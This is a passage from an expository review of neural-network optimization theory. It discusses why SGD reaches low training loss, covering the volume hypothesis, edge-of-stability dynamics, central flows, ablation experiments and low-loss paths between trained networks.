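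Random drawing is much less likely to succeed for larger networks. If each of the 100,000 constrained weights in the previous example must fall within a particular tenth of its range, a single draw succeeds with probability 10^(−100,000). Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about 1 in 10^(360,000,000). The chance of drawing any network with an equally low loss could be higher, because their method tends to underestimate volumes and other networks could reach the same loss. But random drawing would be hopeless even if the chance were millions of orders of magnitude higher.

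Parity shows the difference between the two claims. A network with 30 inputs and 30 hidden ReLU units can compute any parity of those inputs with about 1,000 parameters. If each parameter has to be right to within a thousandth of its range, ln(1/p) is about 7,000, and a learner that could draw a random solution would need only about 700,000 examples to reach 1% error. SGD makes no visible progress on a typical parity of this size. A theory that treated SGD as a Bayesian sampler would therefore predict success on a problem where SGD fails.

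Most of the experiments could not have tested how quickly SGD fits the training set. Mingard and colleagues, for example, discarded any SGD run that failed to fit it within a maximum number of steps, and sampled only Bayesian solutions that fitted it. Scherlis and Belrose, who find a weaker form of the volume hypothesis plausible, say that the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimizer lowers the loss.

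Volume would better explain why training reaches a low loss if bad minima filled almost no space. One theorem shows this for networks with one hidden layer of piecewise-linear units and Gaussian inputs. With enough data and a suitable number of units, the regions containing suboptimal differentiable minima have an exponentially smaller total volume than those containing global minima. But a region's volume does not determine how many training paths lead into it or how long they take.

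Random search becomes practical near a good solution that gradient training has already found. Researchers have adapted large pretrained language models to new tasks by randomly changing the weights of many copies in parallel and combining the best copies. This performed competitively with standard methods. So good weight settings can be common near a pretrained model even though they are extremely rare in the parameter space as a whole.

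### Whether results on Bayesian learning apply to SGD

The volume of parameter settings that compute a function determines how often random drawing finds that function. How often SGD finds it depends instead on the volume of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. For example, a loss function of one parameter might have two valleys of equal width, both with flat floors at zero loss, but one floor is 50 times as wide as the other. A random draw that lands on one of the floors lands on the wider one 98% of the time, but gradient descent from a random start in the valleys reaches the wider floor only half the time. The volume hypothesis requires the two volumes to be roughly proportional in real networks.

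SGD would sample from the posterior under special conditions. Physicists describe a particle that slides downhill while random collisions push it about by the Langevin equation:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW

Here W is pure random motion and T is the temperature. Over a long enough time, the particle visits each setting with frequency proportional to e^(−L/T). The posterior is this distribution at a particular temperature. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow this equation if its gradient noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction.

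Real gradient noise does not meet these conditions. If a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, every batch has zero gradient, so SGD stops instead of moving on to other solutions. In the two-parameter network, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. A run from (2, 0.1) therefore ends near (2.06, 0.49), while the posterior spreads over the whole curve ab = 1. Scherlis and Belrose note that even where the Langevin equation applies, reaching the posterior would take unrealistically long.

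*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the more limited claim that SGD with a constant step size approaches an optimum and then bounces around it, and that suitable settings make this bouncing approximate the posterior. This describes how SGD behaves near one optimum, but not which of several distant optima it reaches. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2017) presents evidence that uneven noise keeps SGD on deep networks far from such an equilibrium, and attributes the networks' good generalization to this behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose think SGD probably does not sample the posterior, but they consider a weaker version of the idea reasonable, in which volume determines which basin SGD reaches but not where it ends up within that basin.

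The critic's partial retraction in 2026 led to a discussion of the same gap. One participant suggested that singular learning theory had already explained why SGD generalizes, since simpler functions fill more volume and should be easier to find. Another, who knew the theory better, replied that it shows Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize badly, but that showing something is possible does not explain why it happens, especially with a different learning method. This participant still expected the posterior probabilities of different regions to determine much of what SGD does, but conceded that this had yet to be shown. A third objection was that the theory shows networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

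Participants also disagreed about whether λ matters most at realistic dataset sizes. The score nL₀ + λ ln n leaves out smaller terms, including one from the constant C in the volume formula. These terms shrink relative to the rest of the score as n grows, but in a network with millions of parameters they could be large for any real dataset. Even for a²b², the share of the square with loss below ε falls about sevenfold between ε = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁶, which suggests an exponent of 0.43 when λ is 0.5. Some participants thought only experiments could settle whether the approximation works, while others expected theory to help.

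### Stochastic collapse

SGD's noise can also favour regions for reasons unrelated to their volume. Feng Chen, Kunin and colleagues studied this in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) by considering sets of parameter values that SGD can never leave once it enters them, whichever batches it draws. In one such set, two hidden units are identical, and in another, a ReLU unit has only zero weights. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

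These sets have zero volume, because almost any small change to the parameters leads out of them, so a Bayesian learner with a smooth prior has zero probability of ending exactly on one. But SGD can converge to them, just as it can converge to a saddle where its noise vanishes. Feng Chen and colleagues derived a condition for this convergence, which depends on how the curvature around the set compares with the strength of the noise. They found vanishing and duplicate units in trained deep networks, and showed that converging to these sets can improve generalization in a simple linear model.

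The two-parameter network with targets 1 and −0.8 is a small example of how SGD and a Bayesian learner can reach different functions from the same data. SGD that starts near the saddle at the origin can settle there, although the loss is 0.005 above the minimum. If half the squared error is the negative log-probability and the prior densities are equal, 10,000 examples would make the posterior density on the curve of minima about e⁵⁰ times that at the origin.

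Stochastic collapse also leads to simple functions, so SGD's tendency to find simple solutions is not enough to show that volume is the cause. The collapse does not explain low training loss either, since in this example it keeps the loss slightly above the minimum, and training without batch noise can also reach a low loss.

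## Experiments that change one ingredient of training

An experimenter can test whether SGD needs an ingredient, such as sampling noise, by repeating a training run with only that ingredient changed. If the loss still becomes low, the ingredient was not necessary in that setting. If the loss stays high, the result is harder to interpret, because engineers have tuned the step size and other settings for the original recipe, and the changed version may only need different settings. Many of these experiments also report accuracy on new images, which can fall even when the training loss is as low as before.

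### Random labels and random images

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label and kept the labels fixed throughout training. They left the step sizes and all other settings unchanged. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, still reached 100% training accuracy, as did a fully connected network with three hidden layers. Two other networks reached 99.8% and 99.3%. On new images, all of them did about as well as chance.

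With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then fell quickly. Total training time increased by "a small constant factor". On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, compared with 99.5% of the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted these too, and began to fit them sooner than real images with random labels. They suggest this is because noise images differ more from one another than real images of the same class do. This agrees with the kernel calculation, in which opposite errors on similar inputs are the slowest to shrink.

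Part of the explanation is capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any targets on n examples with d inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, and each of their networks had over a million. But the theorem only shows that a solution exists, so it doesn't explain why SGD found one in the experiment.

Low training loss therefore doesn't require natural images or meaningful labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that optimization must be easy for different reasons than those that make networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains which accounts of generalization the result rules out. If these networks could represent only simple functions, they would have had a high training error on random labels.

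### Training without sampling noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried to match SGD with full-batch gradient descent, training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each full-batch row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
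| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Clipped gradients | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on smaller groups of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run made as many passes through the data as SGD but took only one step per pass instead of 390, so its poor result is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Longer training helped, though the loss still rose in sudden spikes. Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, which keeps a single step from moving the parameters too far. With clipping, the training loss became about as low as with SGD.

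The remaining changes affected generalization. When its steps are not very small, SGD behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on the squared length of each batch's gradient. Geiping and colleagues added this kind of penalty explicitly, computing it over fixed groups of images so that it introduced no randomness.

They still randomly flipped and cropped the images on every pass. To remove this randomness, they prepared ten altered copies of each image before training. Once they had chosen the copies and the starting weights, nothing in the full-batch run was random. Full-batch training on these copies reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

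SGD's success on CIFAR-10 therefore does not depend on noise to escape saddles or spurious minima. The clear advantage of sampling is that it takes less computation. The final full-batch method needed ten times as many passes over the data as SGD, and the penalty roughly doubled the computation in each pass.

Further evidence comes from *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025), where SGD and full-batch gradient descent followed nearly the same path on small datasets when step sizes were small.

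### Starting from a network that memorized wrong labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) changed the starting point instead. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave the copies random labels. After a network had memorized these copies, they trained it on the correctly labelled images with plain SGD.

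Starting from the memorizing network, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as quickly as from an ordinary random start. But its accuracy on new images was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from the random start. SGD found a solution close to the memorizing network. The weights moved a distance equal to 21% of the final weight vector's length, compared with 95% from the random start.

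Three common additions to SGD each recovered most of the lost accuracy on their own. Momentum raised the accuracy after memorization to 89.0%, weight decay to 83.2%, and data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered images, to 89.4%. With all three, accuracy reached about 95.3% from both starting points.

Liu and colleagues infer that regularization, such as weight decay, helps guide the search, rather than only selecting among solutions that already fit. They also point out that with all three additions, the weights moved much further, a distance of 12.4 times the length of the final weight vector. The starting weights must then have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so much of the distance may reflect weight decay shrinking the weights rather than a wider search.

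*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that memorizing random labels can help a network learn from different images afterward, or hurt if its later layers become too specialized.

These experiments show that SGD can reach a low training loss from a start that leads to poor generalization, but not that it can do so from any start. The earlier chain of twenty parameters took 730,000 steps from a badly scaled start.

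### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, limited the directions in which the weights could move. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is an ordinary random start and P is a fixed random matrix with d columns. Training could change only the d numbers in z.

Suppose 1,000 parameters form ten groups of 100, and the loss is zero when the sum of each group equals a given number. Only ten conditions have to hold, so the solutions form a 990-dimensional set. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost certainly intersects this set, while a nine-dimensional one almost certainly misses it.

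For real networks, Li and colleagues increased d until accuracy reached 90% of what ordinary training achieved. They measured accuracy on held-out images, except with random labels, where they used training accuracy.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with rearranged pixels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
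| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

They also compared 20 fully connected networks on the digits. The number of parameters varied 24-fold, but the number of dimensions needed varied only 1.33-fold, so extra parameters mostly added dimensions to the set of solutions.

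The data also matter. Random labels required 3.8 dimensions per label, far more than true labels did. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way made the task much harder for the convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related, but no harder for the fully connected one.

However, 90% accuracy is a modest target for handwritten digits. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues could show only that the network needed more than 500,000 dimensions, a large share of its parameters.

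### Why a random subspace can be enough

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found a threshold dimension below which almost every run failed to reach a given loss and above which almost every run succeeded. Lower target losses had higher thresholds.

They explained the threshold geometrically. Two random subspaces through the same point in D dimensions share a line if their dimensions add up to more than D. A theorem by Gordon extends this idea to other shapes. Let s be the effective dimension of the set of directions from the starting point to the low-loss region. A random d-dimensional subspace probably misses the region if d + s is less than D, and probably meets it if d + s is greater. Strictly, the claim about meeting the region holds only for a filled-in, convex version of it.

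For a quadratic bowl with curvatures λᵢ, a start at distance R from the minimum and a target loss of ε, a rough lower estimate of s is

s ≈ Σᵢ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ

Suppose the bowl has 100 directions with curvature 1 and 900 with curvature one millionth. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, each flat direction adds nearly 1 to s and each steep one adds almost nothing. The total is about 896, so roughly 104 dimensions should be enough.

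Starting closer to the minimum lowers the threshold. Larsen and colleagues saw this effect in real networks when they trained all the weights for a few steps before choosing the random subspace.

This theory explains why a small subspace can contain a solution, but not how training finds it. Larsen and colleagues used Adam to search each subspace and counted a run as a success only if it reached a low enough loss. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured dimension therefore depends on both the optimizer and how close a run has to get to the full network's loss.

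Training in a small random subspace also works outside image classification. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studied networks trained to satisfy differential equations. Training in ten random dimensions reached the same loss as training all the parameters, but took longer.

### The steepest directions are not enough

Training in a small subspace works only if the subspace contains useful directions. Larsen and colleagues found that 20 to 60 dimensions could be enough for full accuracy if those dimensions were the main directions of an earlier training run's path. Song and colleagues instead tested the directions of greatest curvature.

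During SGD, the full-batch gradient often lies almost entirely in a few of these directions, about as many as there are classes in the data. Song and colleagues trained networks normally until this happened, then restricted every update to those directions, which they recalculated at each step. The training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each update that lay along those directions, training reduced the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though they had discarded most of the update.

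The effect also appeared before the end of training. They made the switch when a convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy and a transformer 69%.

Their explanation is that the loss surface resembles a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently down. A simple example is

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along x. But x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, so moving only along x can't bring the loss below 0.125. To go lower, training has to move along y, the flatter direction.

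SGD's noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly up the sides of the valley, where the gradient points mostly across it, along the steepest directions. When Song and colleagues switched to full-batch gradient descent with the same small steps, this alignment quickly disappeared. With larger steps, it appeared even without noise, but moving along the steepest directions still didn't reduce the loss.

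These results are compatible with successful training in random subspaces, because a random subspace includes parts of many flat directions. But Song and colleagues' main experiments used only 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, so they do not show whether the same holds for large models.

### Removing skip connections or normalization

A skip connection adds the input of one or a few layers to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction to that input. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues compared networks with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10. Without them, a 56-layer network ended with a higher training error than a 20-layer one.

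The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their inputs on unchanged, so a good solution existed that training did not find. With skip connections, networks of up to 110 layers improved with depth. The networks without skip connections had batch normalization, which standardizes activations within each batch, so normalization alone did not prevent the failure.

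The chain of parameters suggests one reason why skip connections help. In a chain with twenty layers, an input of 1 and a target of 2, each layer multiplies its input by its own parameter w. If every w starts at 0.5, gradient descent with a step size of 0.02 needs about 360,000 steps to bring the loss below 0.0001. With a skip connection, each layer multiplies its input by 1 + w instead. If every w then starts at 0, the loss falls from 0.5 to below 0.0001 in two steps.

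But this second chain is the same as the first with every w starting at 1, so better starting weights could do everything the skip connections do here. Something similar can work in real networks. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers without skip connections or batch normalization, using orthogonal starting weights like those Saxe and colleagues studied.

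Normalization is also unnecessary in some networks of moderate depth. Zhang and colleagues removed batch normalization from their small Inception network, and it still fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly.

### Plain SGD compared with Adam

At common batch sizes, Adam usually trains language models faster than plain SGD. Both methods descend the same loss surface, so the surface alone cannot explain the difference.

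In 2023 Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam's lead on transformers remained in full-batch training, which suggests that sampling noise is not the main cause. The following year, they proposed that rare words are. To see how this could work, suppose each word has one parameter and let pᵢ be the frequency of word i:

L = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(θᵢ − 1)²

If the most common word has a frequency of 0.1, gradient descent with a step size of 10 learns it in one step, and a step size above 20 makes training diverge. For a word with a frequency of 0.0001, each step of size 10 removes only 0.1% of the error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps. One such word hardly affects the loss, but thousands of them can account for much of it. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so the parameters of common and rare words move at similar speeds.

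Another proposed cause is that curvature differs greatly between the parts of a transformer, so no single step size suits them all. This example can't distinguish the two explanations, because the curvature for each word equals its frequency. If Adam still outperformed SGD on data in which all words were equally common, rare words could not be the whole cause.

Song and colleagues' measurements fit the curvature explanation. They trained a transformer with full batches and measured how far each method moved along the flatter part of the gradient, divided by that part's size. For gradient descent, this ratio was its step size, 0.01. It was 0.08 for gradient descent with momentum, 0.47 for Adam without momentum and 2.66 for Adam with momentum. Methods with higher ratios reduced the loss faster. This is a correlation, though, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences.

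The comparison also depends on batch size. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that plain SGD can train language models well when the batches are small. The rare-word example may explain why. The rare word needs about 4,600 steps regardless of batch size, and batches a hundredth as large allow a hundred times as many steps on the same text. This helps unless the extra noise forces SGD to take much smaller steps.

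Part of Adam's advantage may therefore come from large batches, which developers use to keep many processors busy. If so, language models can be trained to a low loss without Adam, but Adam takes fewer steps. It is less clear whether small batches would let plain SGD match Adam in the largest models.

### Necessary and replaceable ingredients

Of the ingredients tested, movement in the flatter directions seems most likely to be necessary. When Song and colleagues removed it, the loss stopped falling for every optimizer they tried, including Adam. Networks can reach a low training loss on CIFAR-10 without natural labels or sampling noise. Other methods can replace skip connections in at least some very deep networks, and may be able to replace Adam in language models if the batches are small enough.

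Most of these experiments used small image datasets and many passes through the data, so they are weaker evidence about language-model pretraining, which makes only one or a few passes. For instance, the networks that fit random labels had to see each example many times.

Changing one ingredient at a time can also miss interactions between ingredients. Zhang and colleagues trained a small AlexNet, another convolutional network, which fitted the true labels with weight decay. It also fitted nearly all the random labels when trained without weight decay, but training on random labels with weight decay failed to converge.

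## Measurements of real training runs

In full-batch training, the descent lemma guarantees that every step lowers the loss as long as the sharpness, the maximum curvature of the loss, stays below 2/η, where η is the step size. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during such training. It soon rose to about 2/η and stayed there, so the guarantee no longer applied. From then on, the loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

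### Where the threshold comes from

On the quadratic ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere, a gradient step gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

If S is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so x shrinks to zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and x jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing farther away each time. On a quadratic with many parameters, the same happens separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. With η = 0.01, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 200.

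The descent lemma has the same limit. The decrease in loss that it guarantees shrinks to zero when the curvature bound β reaches 2/η, and above that value the lemma no longer rules out an increase. Convergence proofs in which the loss falls at every step, such as the one by Allen-Zhu and colleagues for very wide networks, therefore do not describe training at the edge of stability.

Smaller steps would restore the guarantee, but training would take many more of them. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. Along the path of gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps.

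They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures, each with two kinds of loss, and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. In another run, they waited until the sharpness had levelled off at 200 and then cut the step size by a third. The sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new threshold of 300. So the step size, not a natural limit of the network, had been holding the sharpness down.

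Nobody has a general explanation for why the sharpness rises in the first place in deep networks. In the two-parameter network, it rises from 0.75 at (0.5, 0.5) to 2 at (1, 1) because the parameters grow. Wider networks sharpen less, which fits the lazy regime, where curvature hardly changes during training.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

The two-parameter network shows how large steps can move training towards flatter minima. Its loss is L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², and the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². Multiplying a and dividing b by the same nonzero number leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to (a, −b) and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant.

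Similar symmetries give deep networks many conserved quantities. For a hidden ReLU unit, gradient flow conserves the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If doubling all of a network's weights leaves its output unchanged, gradient flow conserves the sum of all the squared weights. In 2020 Daniel Kunin and colleagues calculated how finite steps, weight decay and momentum change these quantities, and their formulas matched measurements on a VGG network.

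A conserved quantity can help explain why the loss becomes low. If a² − b² starts at a nonzero value c, gradient flow keeps it at c and so cannot reach the saddle at the origin, where a² − b² is zero. The network's tangent kernel, a² + b², also never drops below |c|, so by the earlier kernel argument the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2|c|t). In a larger network, conserved quantities restrict which parameter values training can reach but don't usually determine the final loss.

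Gradient descent conserves a² − b² only approximately. Each step multiplies it by

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

The change is tiny when the loss is small, but it adds up when the parameters oscillate. With η = 0.2, the threshold is 10. The minimum at (4, 0.25) has a sharpness of about 16, so each step multiplies a small displacement across the valley by about −2.2. The minimum at (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 4.25, so each step shrinks a small displacement to 15% of its size.

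The next table shows a run with η = 0.2 that starts at (3.5, 0.3), close to an unstable minimum. The table's last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point.

| Step | Loss | Sharpness of that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 11.9 |
| 11 | 1.94 | 9.4 |
| 14 | 0.09 | 6.9 |
| 17 | 0.0003 | 6.9 |

The oscillations increase the loss more than a thousandfold, but they also reduce a² − b² until the nearby minima are stable. The run then settles near (2.59, 0.39).

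The final sharpness of 6.9 is well below the threshold, whereas a deep network's sharpness usually stays right at it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that matrix factorization problems like this one often leave such a gap. They constructed another simple function on which training ends just below the threshold, and analysed it rigorously. In a deep network, progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness back up after the oscillations have reduced it, but nothing does so in the two-parameter network.

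### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why oscillation reduces the sharpness of general losses. Suppose the parameters are displaced by x from a point θ along the sharpest direction u, and let S be the sharpness at θ. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The second term pushes the parameters back across the valley and causes the oscillation. Its sign flips whenever x does, so it largely cancels over two steps. The third term depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. At each step it also pushes the parameters toward lower sharpness, more strongly as the oscillation grows. A quadratic approximation leaves this term out, so it predicts divergence.

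Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S be the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and let γ = ‖∇S‖². To a first approximation,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − γxₜ²/2)

While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. When y becomes positive, the oscillation starts to grow. Once x² exceeds 2α/γ, the sharpness falls, and after it drops below the threshold, the oscillation shrinks. Damian and colleagues note that a smooth version of these equations is equivalent to a standard predator-prey model, with excess sharpness as the prey and the oscillation as the predator.

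Under certain conditions, gradient descent provably stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss falls steadily on that path, which explains why the actual run's loss falls over longer periods despite its spikes. Progress is still fast because the limit on sharpness removes only two directions of movement. The theory's predictions closely matched the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer.

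The proof covers a limited number of steps and only one unstable direction, and it assumes progressive sharpening rather than deriving it. Self-stabilization therefore explains why the sharpness stops rising near 2/η, but not why it rises to that level in deep networks. In the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) said the main lesson is that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, not because the curvature was already small.

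### Central flows

Several eigenvalues of the Hessian often reach 2/η during a run, and the oscillations then become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided tracking each oscillation by following the average path between them. With one unstable direction, they modelled this path by

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Along this path, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²γ). The derivation requires the sharpness to stay exactly at 2/η, so this rate must be zero. That gives σ² = 2α/γ, with no free parameter to fit to the data.

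Substituting this value removes from the gradient the part that would change the sharpness. The loss on the smooth path therefore falls at the rate

η[‖∇L‖² − (∇L·∇S)²/‖∇S‖²]

which is never negative. The actual loss is higher because the parameters bounce between the sides of the valley. Its average exceeds the loss on the smooth path by σ²/η. This splits an erratic loss curve into steady progress and a calculable contribution from oscillation.

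Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested three image architectures on a subset of CIFAR-10 and three sequence architectures on a synthetic sorting task. They trained with gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, a relative of Adam that lacks momentum. The smooth path generally stayed close to the actual parameters over long runs, while gradient flow moved away from them. The smooth path also predicted the averaged loss and the size of the oscillations, even when three directions were unstable at once.

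The predictions became less accurate at larger step sizes, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units. They were also usually worse for cross-entropy, the loss most language models use, than for squared error. The derivation is not rigorous, and the method covers only full-batch training without momentum. Computing a central flow requires third derivatives, which limited the tests to small networks.

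Despite these limits, central flows come closer than most theories to numerically predicting the path of a real training run. Researchers can also use them to isolate causes. When experimenters removed the curvature-reducing term from the flow for RMSProp, the flow moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp therefore makes progress partly by avoiding high curvature, as well as by adjusting its steps to the curvature it meets.

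None of this guarantees a low final loss. A central flow can stop wherever lowering the loss further would raise the sharpness above its limit. In the two-parameter network, every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2, so none is stable for gradient descent with a step size above 1. The theory explains why training can tolerate large steps, but not why low-loss solutions exist within the stable region or why the flow reaches them.

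### The edge of stability with random batches

With random batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η and does not always settle. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, "batch sharpness", does settle at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Batch sharpness is generally larger than the sharpness of the full loss, so when it reaches 2/η, the sharpness of the full loss is still below that value.

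The self-stabilization equations suggest how large the gap is. Let v be the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, and let the sharpness be Δ below 2/η. Each step then multiplies the displacement x by −(1 − ηΔ) and adds noise of variance η²v. The average of x² settles at about ηv/(2Δ). To balance progressive sharpening, this average must equal 2α/γ, which gives

Δ = ηγv/(4α)

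*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) gives the same formula. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch size doubles the gap if nothing else changes. Sampling noise makes the parameters fluctuate before they become unstable, and these fluctuations reduce the sharpness just as oscillations do.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, found that SGD can favor sharp solutions over flat ones in an exactly solvable case, deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rather than the largest one. SGD implicitly penalizes large batch gradients, so among equally good solutions it favors the one whose gradients vary least between batches.

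Consider a network with two layers, two independent inputs of variance 1, and two outputs that should each copy one input. Let the layers multiply the signal for output i by 1/pᵢ and then by pᵢ. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and s on the second, the average squared gradient on a single example is

(1 + s²)(1/p₁² + 1/p₂²) + 2(p₁² + s²p₂²)

The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is 2(p₁² + 1/p₁² + p₂² + 1/p₂²), which is lowest, at 8, when p₁ and p₂ are both 1. If s = 1, those values also minimize the gradient noise, so SGD is biased toward the flattest solution. If s = 0.1, the gradient noise is lowest when p₁² is about 0.71 and p₂² is about 7.1. The eigenvalues there sum to 18.7, more than twice the minimum. A large p₂ adds little gradient noise because the second output has little noise to amplify.

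Xu and colleagues also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that sampling noise caused it. Cohen and Kaur observed a different kind of sharpening, which also occurs without random batches. Xu and colleagues say their theory does not explain the edge of stability because it assumes small, stable steps.

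The model concerns a choice between solutions with the same loss, so it does not explain why training reaches any of them. But it undermines the broader claim that SGD works because it tends toward flat regions.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two runs from different random starts usually end far apart in parameter space. In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, independently found curved paths between such endpoints along which the training loss stayed low. Straight lines between the same endpoints crossed regions of much higher loss. The solutions that SGD finds in large networks are therefore not necessarily isolated minima.

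The two-parameter network shows both cases. The loss is zero at (2, ½), at (½, 2) and along the curve ab = 1 between them, but it is 0.16 at the midpoint of the straight line joining them. Every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where a is zero, so the loss has to rise to ½. Adding one hidden unit removes this barrier, because the new unit can gradually replace the first unit's contribution. The first unit's weights can then pass through zero and change sign without affecting the output.

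In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested when a run's outcome becomes insensitive to sampling noise. They trained a network for some number of steps, then trained two copies of it, each with a different random order of examples. They measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. When they copied a standard CIFAR-10 network at the very start, the error rose sharply in the middle of the line. When they copied it after about 3% of training, the error hardly rose. For a larger network on ImageNet, they had to wait until about 20% of training to get the same result.

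Early in training, random batches therefore help determine which connected region a run enters. After that, they seem to affect only where in that region the run ends. This is compatible with the finding that full-batch training can reach a similarly low loss, since many regions may contain good solutions.

Some barriers between independent runs arise because two networks can have the same units in a different order. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, changes the parameters but not the function. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one trained network to match those of another. For very wide networks on CIFAR-10, this almost completely removed the barrier along the straight line between the two, but narrower networks still had one.

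Measurements of low-loss paths between trained networks start from two successful runs, so they cannot show whether bad minima exist elsewhere or how SGD avoids them. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. also had to use an optimizer to find their paths. A low-loss path between two solutions doesn't imply that either is easy to reach from a random start.

### The river valley

The shape of the loss surface matters in practice when developers of language models reduce the step size. Many developers keep the step size constant for most of pretraining and lower it quickly near the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase, then drops sharply when they lower the step size.

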